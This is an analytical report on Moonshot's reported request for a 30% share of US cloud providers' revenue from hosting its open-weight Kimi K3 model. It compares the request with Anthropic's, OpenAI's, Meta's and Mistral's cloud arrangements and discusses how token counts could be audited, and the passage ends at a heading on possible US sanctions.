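Credits raise a similar problem. A start-up that receives $100,000 in free cloud credits could spend all of it on K3. The host would collect no cash, so Moonshot's 30% share of cash revenue would be zero, compared with $30,000 at list prices. But Moonshot could argue that its model had helped the host win a new customer. The two sides could settle on a minimum payment per million tokens, which would also limit the effect of large discounts.

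Many companies instead promise to spend a certain amount with a cloud provider over several years in exchange for a lower price on everything they buy. The host then has to decide how much of the discount belongs to K3. It could reasonably spread the discount evenly across all the services, but without a rule in the contract, it could also assign most of the discount to K3 and reduce its payment to Moonshot.

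Revenue from reserved capacity is harder to divide. AWS customers can buy "Provisioned Throughput", paying for a set amount of capacity instead of for each token (*Amazon Bedrock pricing*, 2025). Microsoft says Azure customers can move some reserved capacity between models. If K3 were included in an arrangement like this, a customer might pay $10,000 a month and use K3 for 20% of its tokens. Because K3 is very large, those tokens might take half the computing time. Moonshot's 30% would be $600 if the contract divided the money by tokens and $1,500 if it divided it by computing time. The contract would also have to cover capacity that the customer paid for but never used.

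A host may also charge more because of its own work. Some of the faster offers on OpenRouter cost $4.50 for input and $22.50 for output, an average of $9.00 with three input tokens per output token. Moonshot's 30% would be $2.70 instead of $1.80, although the host paid for the extra speed. With fine-tuned versions of K3, Moonshot could claim a share of the token sales because the versions are built on its model, while the host could say that the training fee and any higher price reflect its own service.

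When two companies sell K3 together, the contract needs to specify whose revenue counts. Fireworks runs K3 for customers who buy it through Microsoft. If a customer paid $6.00 and Microsoft kept $1.20, a 30% share would be $1.80 based on the customer's payment, or $1.44 based on the $4.80 Fireworks received. Moonshot should not collect on both amounts, since it would be charging twice for the same tokens.

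The rate could also change with sales. Suppose Moonshot took 10% of a host's first $10 million in sales, 20% of the next $40 million and 30% of everything above that. On sales of $100 million, it would receive $24 million, or 24%, even though the top rate is 30%. Each rate should apply only to sales within its band, because if passing $50 million raised the rate on all sales from 20% to 30%, one more dollar of sales would cost the host about $5 million.

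A fixed fee per token would avoid most of these arguments, but it would not adjust when prices fell. A fee of $1.80 per million tokens is 30% of K3's average launch price but 39% of Microsoft's price for K3.1 Pro.

### Who checks the count?

The host records how many tokens it sells, and it owes Moonshot less if it reports fewer. At a 30% rate, a host that left out 5% of $100 million in K3 sales would save $1.5 million. That is a small sum for Microsoft or Amazon to risk a lawsuit over, so honest mistakes and disagreements about the rules are probably a bigger danger than fraud.

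Customers' bills provide some protection against underreporting. A host that charges by the token wants to bill customers for every token they use, so it would have to keep a second set of figures to report fewer to Moonshot. Bedrock's billing records are already detailed, and in August AWS extended a feature that lets customers break down their Bedrock costs by user and role. Bills are less useful for credits and reserved capacity, where the customer's payment doesn't depend directly on how much K3 it uses.

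Moonshot could start by asking for monthly totals of new input, cached input and output tokens, along with the revenue from each, because their prices differ so much. Without this detail, Vantage estimated that the 33.9 billion K3 tokens Moonshot sold through OpenRouter on 11 October were worth $112,600, using list prices and ignoring the cache discount. At the prices Vantage recorded for that traffic, they were worth about $28,000. A 30% share would be roughly $34,000 by the first method and $8,400 by the second.

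An outside auditor could then compare the totals with the host's invoices and server records, and tell Moonshot only whether the payment was right. Such contracts often make the paying company pay for the audit if it underpaid by more than a set percentage.

The auditor could also check whether the totals are plausible for the hardware. At SemiAnalysis' cost of $0.058 per million tokens, a GB300 chip that costs $2.31 an hour processes about 40 million tokens an hour, and a full rack nearly 3 billion. A host that used ten racks for K3 but reported only one rack's worth of tokens would have to explain the difference. This check would catch only large errors, because the number of tokens varies with speed, caching and how busy the chips are.

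Moonshot could buy K3 from the host through an ordinary account, send prompts of known length and check the bill. It offers its own tool for counting tokens, so it would know roughly what to expect. Small differences might come from instructions that the host adds and the customer doesn't see. A correct bill for Moonshot's test account would not prove that the host had reported everyone else's usage.

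The most thorough check would use a record of every request. To confirm independently that the law firm's prompt contained 20,000 tokens, Moonshot would need to run the text, a client's contract, through its own counter. Better evidence for the count would therefore show Moonshot more of the customer's information.

凤凰网's *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026) listed access to customer data among the unsettled issues in the talks, while 腾讯科技, retelling the same Reuters report, listed usage data. Usage data would normally be enough to calculate a payment, so a demand for customers' prompts would be hard to justify as an audit.

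A company can record a lot about a request without keeping its text. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains that the published sessions include the time and length of each request, with a code in place of every block of 64 input tokens. Matching codes show which parts of a session repeat, so an auditor could use similar records to check a host's claim that most of the input came from the cache.

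If such records identified customers, Moonshot could still see when a law firm was busy and how long its documents were. It might also recognise a standard document by computing the document's codes itself, unless the host used a secret key to create them. The people whose sessions SemiAnalysis published had agreed to take part, but a cloud company would need its customers' permission or a contract that already allowed the sharing.

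A safer method would keep the detailed records inside the host's systems, where the auditor could choose a random sample of requests and run Moonshot's token counter on them. Only the counts would leave those systems, and Moonshot would receive a single figure for the size of any error. This would fit Amazon's promise not to share customers' content with the companies that supply its models, although customers might still object to an auditor's software processing their prompts.

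The two companies could avoid counting revenue by agreeing on a fixed annual fee. Moonshot would know its income in advance and would need no access to customers' data, but it would earn nothing extra if K3 sold better than expected. A guaranteed minimum plus a share of sales above a certain level would give Moonshot some of that extra income, and the companies would need an audit only in years when sales came near that level.

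## How do the clouds split revenue with the makers of closed models?

Anthropic kept about $84 of every $100 that customers spent on its Claude models through Amazon and Google in 2025, but it seems to pay for the computing out of that share. Moonshot is asking for up to $30, and the cloud company that hosts K3 pays for the computing itself. After computing costs, the two developers could end up with similar amounts. The closest precedent for Moonshot's request is an arrangement Microsoft had with OpenAI until April 2026, under which OpenAI reportedly received only about 20%.

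### Two ways to sell the same model

A cloud company can sell a model as its own service and pay the developer part of the revenue. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models on Azure this way, and Moonshot wants the same arrangement for K3. Alternatively, the developer can sell the model through the cloud company's catalogue. The customer then pays for it on the monthly cloud bill, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon and Google on these terms.

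Moonshot's 30% and Amazon's 16% are not directly comparable, because the first is the developer's share of revenue and the second is the cloud's. A 30% share for Moonshot leaves the cloud 70%, while a 16% fee for Amazon leaves Anthropic 84%.

Payments for Kimi K3 would go from the customer to the cloud and then to the developer, as they do for closed models. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon collects the money and passes on Anthropic's part. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* reports that customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and that Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it on Anthropic's behalf. Some press coverage said that Moonshot's request inverts the usual arrangement, since the cloud would pay the developer instead of charging it. That is a fair description of the contracts, but the bigger differences are in who counts as the seller and who pays for the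 chips.

Which company counts as the seller has a large effect on the revenue a developer reports. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) uses the example of a customer who pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service. The accounting depends on which company is the "principal", which controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, and which is only an agent. Anthropic considers itself the principal, so it records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some sales through partners such as Microsoft. American accounting rules allow both methods, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

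On $100 of cloud sales, Moonshot would probably record only its $30 share as revenue, because it neither runs K3 for the cloud's customers nor sets the price they pay. Anthropic could record the full $100 for the same sales on Bedrock, so investors who compare the two companies' revenue need to allow for the difference.

### What the marketplaces charge for ordinary software

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all run marketplaces where their cloud customers can buy other companies' software. Microsoft and Google each cut their standard fee from 20% to 3% in 2021. Amazon adopted 3% for most software subscriptions in January 2024, with rates as low as 1.5% for the largest private contracts. The fee is low because the marketplace provides little more than a listing, billing and access to customers, while the seller runs the software at its own expense.

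Moonshot had already put Kimi on Amazon's marketplace before it launched K3. At the standard fee it would keep $97 of each $100 in sales, but it would have to serve the customers from its own scarce chips. Moonshot had to turn subscribers away in July, so it was better off receiving $30 of each $100 from customers Amazon could serve than seeking $97 from customers it lacked the chips to serve itself.

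### Anthropic

Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion of its models through Amazon and Google in 2025. That was 47% of its revenue, up from 11% in 2023. According to a Chinese-language report by 龙, Reuters obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus and calculated that the company had paid the two clouds about $351 million for distribution, or 16% of those sales. The fee is much higher than the 3% for ordinary software, but Amazon and Google also promote Claude through their own sales teams and build it into their model services.

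The fee may have risen steeply in 2026. Anthropic filed its S-1, the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its fees to "channel partners" grew by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The headline gives this increase as the total, which is nearly right because Anthropic spent only $120 million on all its sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2025. The total for the first half of 2026 must therefore be between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion.

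Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's $16.286 billion in revenue during those six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion. If all the fees went to the clouds, they took roughly 35% of those sales.

The fee was probably lower than 35%, because channel partners can also include consultancies and resellers. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that excluding the clouds' share would reduce the company's revenue by 6% to 10%. Since 48% of sales go through clouds, that implies a fee of 13% to 21%. Reuters's calculated rate for 2025 falls within this range, and 35% is well above it. But the source may have used older figures, and Anthropic signed new agreements with Google in March and Amazon in April. The available evidence puts Anthropic's share for early 2026 between $65 and $87 of every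 $100 in cloud sales.

OpenAI told its investors and staff that Anthropic's accounting method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. In 2025 the difference was only about $351 million on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, but for the first half of 2026 alone it could be as much as $2.8 billion.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs came to 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). This probably includes training new models as well as answering customers' requests, so serving Claude alone should cost less. Anthropic hasn't published a separate figure for serving customers who buy through clouds. It says it is responsible for delivering the service, which suggests that it bears that cost, and a cloud company could hardly cover it from a 16% fee.

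### OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI used to pay each other a share of their revenue. Press reports in 2025 put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at about 20% of its revenue. Citing an unnamed source, TechCrunch reported in November 2025 that Microsoft gave OpenAI about 20% of what it earned from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure.

When a company spent $100 with OpenAI directly, OpenAI kept about $80 and paid for the computing out of that. When the company spent the same amount on the same model through Azure, Microsoft kept about $80 and paid for the computing, and OpenAI received about $20.

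The $20 is a good comparison for Moonshot's $30 because neither developer had to pay for serving the model. OpenAI had more to offer, since its weights were secret and Microsoft was for years the only big cloud that could sell its leading models. But Microsoft had also invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, so the 20% was only part of what it paid. Moonshot asked for a share up to 50% larger for weights that anyone can download, but without any such investment from the clouds.

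Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in late April 2026. The new terms ended Microsoft's exclusivity and let OpenAI offer all its products through other clouds, according to TMTPost's *Cloud Platforms Regain AI “Pricing Power”*. Under the terms the companies announced, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from Azure sales, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to continue at the same rate until 2030, up to a total cap.

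Amazon said almost immediately that it would bring OpenAI's models to Bedrock. Customers could buy the newest one there from 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The model runs on Bedrock's software, so Amazon seems to have a working copy of the weights even though the public can't download them. Amazon's announcement doesn't give the revenue split. If Amazon passed on $80 of each $100 customers spent and OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of that $80, OpenAI would keep $64, but both the $80 and Microsoft's claim to a share of it are guesses.

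TMTPost argues that the clouds are gaining bargaining power over developers, because customers who can choose from many models on one platform start to see them as interchangeable. Bedrock does offer many models, and it added another closed one, Grok 4.6, three weeks before GPT-6 Astra (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026). But TMTPost gives no percentages, and OpenAI can now also play Amazon off against Microsoft. A confirmed rise in Anthropic's fees from 16% to 35% would be much stronger evidence.

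### The splits side by side

The table shows how much of each $100 from a customer reaches the developer, before the developer pays any costs of its own.

| Arrangement | Reaches the developer | Who pays for serving | Who holds the weights | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription on a cloud marketplace, standard fee | $97 | Developer | Developer | Disclosed by the clouds |
| Claude through Amazon and Google, 2025 | About $84 | Anthropic, apparently | Anthropic, with copies on the clouds' machines | Reported: Reuters' calculation from a draft prospectus |
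| Claude through the clouds, first half of 2026 | $65 to $87 | Anthropic, apparently | Anthropic, with copies on the clouds' machines | Estimated from disclosed and reported figures |
| OpenAI's own sales, after paying Microsoft | About $80 | OpenAI | OpenAI, with a licence for Microsoft | Reported |
| OpenAI's models on Azure, before April 2026 | About $20 | Microsoft | OpenAI, with a licence for Microsoft | Reported |
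| OpenAI's models on Azure, since April 2026 | No revenue share | Microsoft | OpenAI, with a licence for Microsoft | Disclosed by the companies |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI, with a copy on Amazon's machines | None |
| K3 on the three clouds, as requested | Up to $30 | Cloud company | Anyone who downloads them | Reported |

The developers that receive $65 or more generally pay for serving, while those that receive $30 or less don't. (Bedrock, Foundry and Vertex also carried other companies' open models before K3, usually on different terms.)

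### What remains after computing

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud company spends $35 on hardware, power and staff to serve $100 worth of either Claude or K3. If it rents the same capacity to Anthropic for $50, it makes a $15 profit.

| | Closed model, 16% fee | Closed model, 35% fee | K3, 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer receives | $84 | $65 | $30 |
| Developer pays for computing | $50 | $50 | $0 |
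| **Developer has left** | **$34** | **$15** | **$30** |
| Cloud keeps from the sale | $16 | $35 | $70 |
| Cloud receives for computing | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Cloud spends on computing | $35 | $35 | $35 |
| **Cloud has left** | **$31** | **$50** | **$35** |

With a 16% fee, the developer of the closed model is left with only $4 more than Moonshot, although its share of revenue is almost three times as large. With a 35% fee, it is left with half as much as Moonshot. More generally, a developer that receives $84 is left with more than Moonshot only if its computing bill is below $54, and one that receives $65 only if its bill is below $35.

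Both developers still have to pay for research and training out of what is left. Moonshot takes less risk, however, because the cloud company pays for any idle chips. In return, the cloud company keeps the whole saving when serving gets cheaper, because Moonshot's share is fixed at 30% of revenue.

The request was therefore more ambitious than it looks from the percentage alone. Moonshot wanted roughly what Anthropic might keep from a sale after costs, even though Moonshot can't withdraw K3 the way Anthropic can refuse to supply Claude.

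### Investments and computing contracts

Amazon and Google have reasons to give Anthropic a good rate that don't apply to Moonshot. Amazon owns about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, according to the final prospectus figures in El Folio's *Anthropic* (2026). They hold a class of non-voting shares whose owners Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as "primarily strategic business partners". If Amazon cut its fee by $10, about $1.46 of Anthropic's gain would belong to Amazon as a shareholder.

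Selling Claude could benefit Amazon far more by raising the value of its Anthropic shares than through fees. Amazon's stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper in an April filing, according to Fortune (2026). That figure used a valuation of $380 billion for Anthropic, which investors later raised to $965 billion. A 1% rise in a $74 billion stake is worth $740 million, more than twice the fees that Amazon and Google together earned from selling Claude in 2025. Amazon has reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). An investor with gains like these might accept a low fee to help Claude grow faster.

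Anthropic is also one of the clouds' biggest customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. The Amazon commitment averages $11 billion a year over ten years, and the Google commitment averages about $16.5 billion a year until July 2033. At the early 2026 rate, Anthropic's channel fees to all its partners would total only about $5.5 billion a year, so most of what the clouds collect from Anthropic comes from renting it computers.

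These computing contracts make the 16% fee hard to interpret. A cloud company could lower its fee and charge more for computing, or do the reverse, and still earn the same amount. The contracts also cover model training and Anthropic's direct sales, so an outsider can't tell what share of them is for Claude's sales on Bedrock.

Some of the money Amazon provides to Anthropic returns to Amazon. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in financing, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches certain targets for computing capacity under their commercial agreements, and Anthropic can spend such money on Amazon's chips. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion in older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. Zinner explains that when these fall due, Amazon may choose to subtract them from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. If those agreements include sales of Claude, Anthropic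 could receive much less than $84 in cash for a time, even if the split stayed the same.

Microsoft's ties with OpenAI cause the same difficulty. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells it computing capacity, so it could profit from OpenAI's growth in both ways, whatever revenue share the two companies agreed on.

None of the three American clouds is known to own part of Moonshot. Moonshot rents some of Amazon's data centres for its business abroad, but nobody has reported a spending commitment like Anthropic's. Amazon can't expect to recover much of a payment to Moonshot through shares or computing contracts, so sales of K3 and later Kimi models alone have to justify the payment.

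## How had Azure, Bedrock and Vertex hosted open models before K3?

Before K3, the three clouds ran dozens of open models and sold them by the token, mostly without any known payment to the developers. The main exception is Meta's Llama models. In 2023, Meta said it wanted part of what the big clouds earned from reselling Llama, and according to a 2025 court filing, some hosts did share their revenue. Moonshot was therefore asking for something another developer already had. But no American cloud is known to have paid a Chinese developer for downloadable weights before September 2026.

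A cloud company can run an open model itself and sell the tokens, another company can sell the model through the cloud's catalogue, or customers can install it on machines they rent from the cloud. Who gets the revenue depends largely on which arrangement they use.

### Azure

Microsoft's model catalogue has more than 1,900 entries. According to Microsoft, outside developers and volunteers supply the vast majority of them, and Microsoft sells the rest itself.

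When Microsoft sells a model directly, it runs the model, bills for it like its other services, provides support and guarantees a level of service. A partner's model can run on the same machines, but the developer sets the licence terms and the price, and customers pay through Azure Marketplace. Microsoft says the developer also chooses which countries the model is sold in and whether customers can buy it by the token or have to install it.

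| | Microsoft sells the model | A developer sells it on Microsoft's machines | The customer installs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer pays for | Tokens or reserved capacity | Usually tokens | Machine time |
| Who sets the price | Presumably Microsoft | The developer | Microsoft, for the machines |
| Who provides support | Microsoft | The developer | Whoever maintains the model |
| Who handles the prompts | Microsoft | Microsoft | The customer |

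Under Microsoft's terms, the developer of an open model has no access to prompts in any of these arrangements. When a developer sells a model on Microsoft's machines, Microsoft is legally the "data processor", meaning it handles data on the customer's behalf. According to Microsoft's *Configure access to Models from Partners and Community*, the service runs every model inside Azure and does not interact with the model's developer.

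That last promise no longer covers the whole catalogue, because Fireworks runs K3 outside Microsoft's systems.

If Moonshot sold K3.1 Pro as a partner, it could set the price and would earn money from sales. Microsoft seems to be selling the model directly, so Moonshot earns money only if a separate contract provides for it.

### Bedrock

Amazon describes the open models it runs on Bedrock as "fully managed", which means that customers send requests and Amazon does everything else. For support, AWS's *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock* directs customers to AWS's forum and support staff rather than to DeepSeek. Permissive licences such as DeepSeek's let hosts, including Amazon, set their own prices.

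By September 2025, Amazon had a rule against sharing prompts or answers with model developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS adds fully managed AI models* (2025), so Moonshot would have needed an exception to see them.

According to IT168, Amazon's customers could already get Kimi models in three ways by July 2026. Amazon ran K2.5 on Bedrock. Customers could also install Kimi's open models on rented machines with Amazon's SageMaker tools, or buy Kimi through AWS Marketplace and pay for what they used.

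The law firm from the earlier examples might get much the same answer whichever way it bought the model, but the choice would affect which company got paid. If it used K2.5 on Bedrock, Amazon would collect the whole price, and the licence would not require Amazon to share any of it. With SageMaker, the firm would rent machines from Amazon. If it bought from Moonshot through the marketplace, Moonshot would receive most of the price but would have to serve the firm using its own scarce chips.

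AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) announced additions from seven developers on 2 December, which AWS said brought Bedrock's total to nearly 100 models. Shaown Nandi, a director of technology at AWS, told SiliconANGLE that the company was "constantly under pressure to add more models". That pressure helps a developer whose model customers ask for by name, but most models on such a long list are easy to do without.

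### Vertex

Google also hosts open models and bills for their use by the token. Before K3, these included versions of Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, as well as Kimi K2 Thinking. Because Google hosts the models, their developers would see prompts only if Google passed them on.

Customers can also install many open models from Model Garden, as they can with K3. The model then runs in the customer's own account, and its developer receives neither the prompts nor the customer's payments.

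Developers of paid models can sell them through Vertex under a contract with Google. The French company Mistral AI partnered with Google Cloud a couple of months before it partnered with Microsoft in February 2024, according to Silicon Canals' *Mistral AI partners with Microsoft*.

A developer that has given its weights away has no say when a host drops its model, as Google did with K2 Thinking in July 2026. A signed agreement could at least require the host to keep a model on sale for a minimum period, which would be useful to Moonshot even at a low revenue share.

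### Llama

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 under a licence that let almost everyone use it for free, including commercially. A company had to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta could refuse, if its products and those of its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly users just before the release.

Fortune (2023) interpreted the clause as a move to lock out rivals, in an article that discussed Snap and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Eight days after the release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave investors another reason for the clause. He said that companies like Microsoft, Amazon and Google would be reselling Llama, and that Meta should get "some portion of the revenue" (Meta, 2023). Meta had already started making such deals, but he did not expect much money from them soon. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, added that Llama would not become a separate line of revenue.

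Moonshot asked for almost exactly the same thing three years later. Neither company's public licence contained a percentage, and both left the price for negotiation. The main difference is which companies had to negotiate:

- Llama 2's threshold applied to a handful of the world's largest technology companies. K3's applies to nearly every established host.
- Meta counted users once, at the time of the release, so a company that grew later could keep using Llama 2 for free. A small K3 host can cross Moonshot's threshold at any time.
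- A company above Meta's threshold needed permission for any use of Llama 2. K3's licence exempts internal use.

Evidence that hosts shared revenue came from *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on pirated copies of their books. According to The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*, a newly unredacted filing in March 2025 disclosed that Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" of companies that offer Llama. The filing did not name the companies, and the percentage is still unknown.

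Meta's public list of hosting partners included Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, and smaller companies such as Groq and Snowflake. Groq and Snowflake had far fewer than 700 million users, so they could host Llama without Meta's permission. The big clouds are therefore the most likely to have paid Meta, although a smaller host might have agreed to pay for early access or technical help.

Other documents from the case add little. *Amicus Brief of Copyright Law Professors* (Atkinson, Barnett, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) cites the revenue sharing as proof that Meta's purpose was commercial, but it relies on a TechCrunch article about the filing. *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) puts Meta's expected revenue from generative AI in 2025 at $2 billion to $3 billion. That forecast covers all generative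 AI, so it doesn't show how much came from hosts.

The amounts were probably small by Meta's standards. Meta makes its money from advertising, and in July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so releasing Llama openly didn't undercut Meta's revenue. Meta hoped that outside developers would find cheaper ways to run Llama, which would reduce Meta's computing bills.

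Unlike Meta, Moonshot has no advertising business. It sells subscriptions and tokens, so a cloud company that hosts K3 competes with its main product. Moonshot therefore has a stronger reason than Meta to insist on a high rate, but it is also much smaller and has more to lose if a big cloud company refuses to host its models.

If Microsoft, Amazon and Google did pay Meta for Llama, they had another advantage in the talks with Moonshot. Each knew the rate it had paid, which Moonshot and others outside the deals could only guess.

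Llama is also a reason to doubt Guandian's claim that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model on Microsoft's cloud to use revenue sharing. Zuckerberg named Microsoft when he described the deals he wanted, and Azure hosted Llama from the start, so Llama probably shared revenue there earlier, unless Meta made an exception for Microsoft.

Meta has since released an open model on easier terms. Muse Glimmer came out in September 2026 under a "clean Apache 2.0 license", which Willison (2026) welcomed. But it has only 30 billion parameters, and Meta designed it for people to run on their own computers. A developer gives up much less hosting revenue by freely licensing a model of that size than by freely licensing one as large as K3.

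### Mistral

Mistral has offered both free and paid models. Azure added Mistral 7B, a small open model, to its catalogue in November 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft partners with Mistral AI in Azure supercomputing deal*. In February 2024, Mistral launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, and kept the weights private. Microsoft agreed to sell Mistral's "premium" models by the token on Azure and to provide supercomputers for training and running them.

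Microsoft also invested €15 million in Mistral, according to SiliconANGLE's *Now a Microsoft partner, Mistral AI challenges OpenAI with three new LLMs* (2024). At Mistral's last valuation of €2 billion, that would buy less than 1% of the company. The stake was too small to have much effect on the revenue split, unlike Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

The original Mistral Large was closed, so it is a precedent for paying a developer but not for paying for open weights. Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, is closer to K3. Anyone could download the weights for research, but a company had to buy a licence from Mistral to run them commercially. All three clouds sold access to the model, so they must have had Mistral's permission. They very likely paid for it, since Mistral charged other companies for commercial use, but the terms are not public.

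Mistral's licence was stricter than Moonshot's. A small start-up can host K3 for free but would have needed a paid licence to host Mistral Large 2.

In December 2025, Mistral returned to a permissive licence with Mistral Large 3. AWS said the model was available first on Bedrock, so Mistral probably gave Amazon a copy in advance. A developer can evidently make a deal with a cloud even when its licence doesn't require one. Amazon might have paid for the early copy, or Mistral might have wanted only the publicity.

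Microsoft has listed Llama 4 and two Mistral models as additions to the models it sells directly. Customers pay Microsoft for these models and can't see whether it shares any of the money with the developers.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence. In March, AWS became the first cloud provider to offer R1 as a fully managed model. It added V3.1 in September, four weeks after DeepSeek released it. Microsoft sells DeepSeek's models directly on Azure, and Google sold both R1 and V3.1 by the token on Vertex. None of the three is reported to have paid DeepSeek.

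Amazon added four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the same day as DeepSeek-V3.1, and more in December and February. Google also sold some Qwen models by the token. Azure customers could install them from a collection maintained by Hugging Face and get help on its user forum. Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence requires no payment, so Amazon and Google could earn money from models that Alibaba, a rival cloud company, had paid to develop. That is probably why Alibaba wanted different terms for Qwen3.8-Max.

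OpenAI's gpt-oss models, also under Apache 2.0, appeared on all three platforms. Amazon needed nobody's permission to offer them, and they were on Bedrock by September 2025, about seven months before Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's leading closed models.

These free models helped the clouds sell open weights as the cheap option. Nandi told SiliconANGLE that one of their attractions was avoiding the "higher licensing costs of some proprietary models". Paying Moonshot 30% of K3 revenue would be a licensing cost of this kind.

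### Kimi before K3

The earlier Kimi models are the best comparison for K3, because the developer and platform are the same but the licence is different. Bedrock added K2 Thinking on 2 December 2025 and K2.5 on 10 February 2026, and Amazon ran both models itself. AWS's *Moonshot AI* describes K2 Thinking as a model for complex maths and coding problems, and K2.5 as a multimodal model, which can work with images as well as text.

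Their licences contained no payment clause. Microsoft and Google had also hosted earlier Kimi models, and no payment for any of these models is known.

Amazon's announcements do not mention payments to Moonshot, but this proves little. Cloud companies rarely discuss such payments when they launch a model, even when they clearly make them, as Amazon does for Claude. Interconnected's account of how hosts usually treated Chinese models and the Chinese reports from September that described revenue sharing as new are better evidence.

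Amazon took much longer to add K3 to Bedrock than its predecessors. K2 Thinking arrived 26 days after its release and K2.5 after 14 days, while K3 arrived eight weeks after Moonshot published the weights. By February, Amazon had a new system for running models, Project Mantle, which AWS said made it quicker to add them, so K3 might have been expected to arrive sooner.

The delay is only weak evidence of a negotiation over money. It could mean that Amazon was waiting for an agreement, which it hadn't needed for K2.5. But K3 is also nearly three times as large as K2.5, and the US Treasury Secretary had threatened to blacklist Moonshot. DeepSeek-R1 took about seven weeks to become a fully managed model on Bedrock, even though its licence required no agreement.

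Amazon got the right to host Kimi K2.5 for free. If it now pays for K3, the reason must be the new licence, stronger demand for the model, or extra help from Moonshot.

### How new was the request?

The idea of charging large hosts for open weights was at least three years old when Moonshot made its request. Meta had announced it in 2023, and Mistral had required a commercial licence for downloadable weights in 2024. Moonshot's request broke mainly with the practice for Chinese open models, which cloud providers were used to getting for free, though some press coverage described it as a break with how open models work in general.

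Unlike Meta, Moonshot required an agreement from medium-sized hosts as well as the largest companies. It also had to persuade hosts to pay for K3 when they had paid nothing to sell earlier Kimi models. Meta avoided that problem by putting its clause in the licence of the first Llama model it released for commercial use.

If the reports about K3 are right, Moonshot is the first Chinese developer known to receive a share of an American cloud's revenue from open weights. Amazon had hosted models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot by February 2026, but there is no sign that it paid any of them for the weights.

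In a negotiation, Moonshot could cite Llama as proof that large clouds will pay for weights they can download. The clouds could reply that they had paid nothing for DeepSeek, Qwen or K2.5. Neither argument supports 30% in particular, because no percentage is public for any of the earlier open models.

The table includes K3 for comparison.

| Model | Licence | Platform | Form of hosting | Known payment to the developer |
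|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and later | Meta's own, with a separate licence for the largest companies | All three | Run by the cloud or installed by the customer | Revenue share from unnamed hosts, rate unknown |
| Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 | Azure | In the catalogue from November 2023 | None known |
| Mistral Large (2024) | Closed | Azure | Run by Microsoft, sold by Mistral | Paid model, split unknown |
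| Mistral Large 2 | Free for research, paid for commercial use | All three | Run by the cloud | Probably paid, terms unknown |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Bedrock | Run by Amazon | None known |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3.1 | MIT | All three | Run by the cloud | None known |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Bedrock and Vertex | Run by the cloud | None known |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Azure | Installed by the customer | None known |
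| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | All three | Run by the cloud | None known |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Modified MIT, with a display clause | Bedrock and Vertex | Run by the cloud | None known |
| Kimi K2.5 | Modified MIT, with a display clause | Bedrock | Run by Amazon | None known |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 License | Bedrock | Run by Amazon | Revenue share reported, rate unknown |

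## Could the US government stop the hosting or the payments?

The US government could stop the payments with blocking sanctions, and it could probably stop American clouds from hosting K3 with an order on foreign technology. Officials have also talked about adding Moonshot to the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that alone would stop neither the payments nor the hosting. As of early December 2026, nobody had reported that the government had listed or sanctioned Moonshot.

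### The accusations

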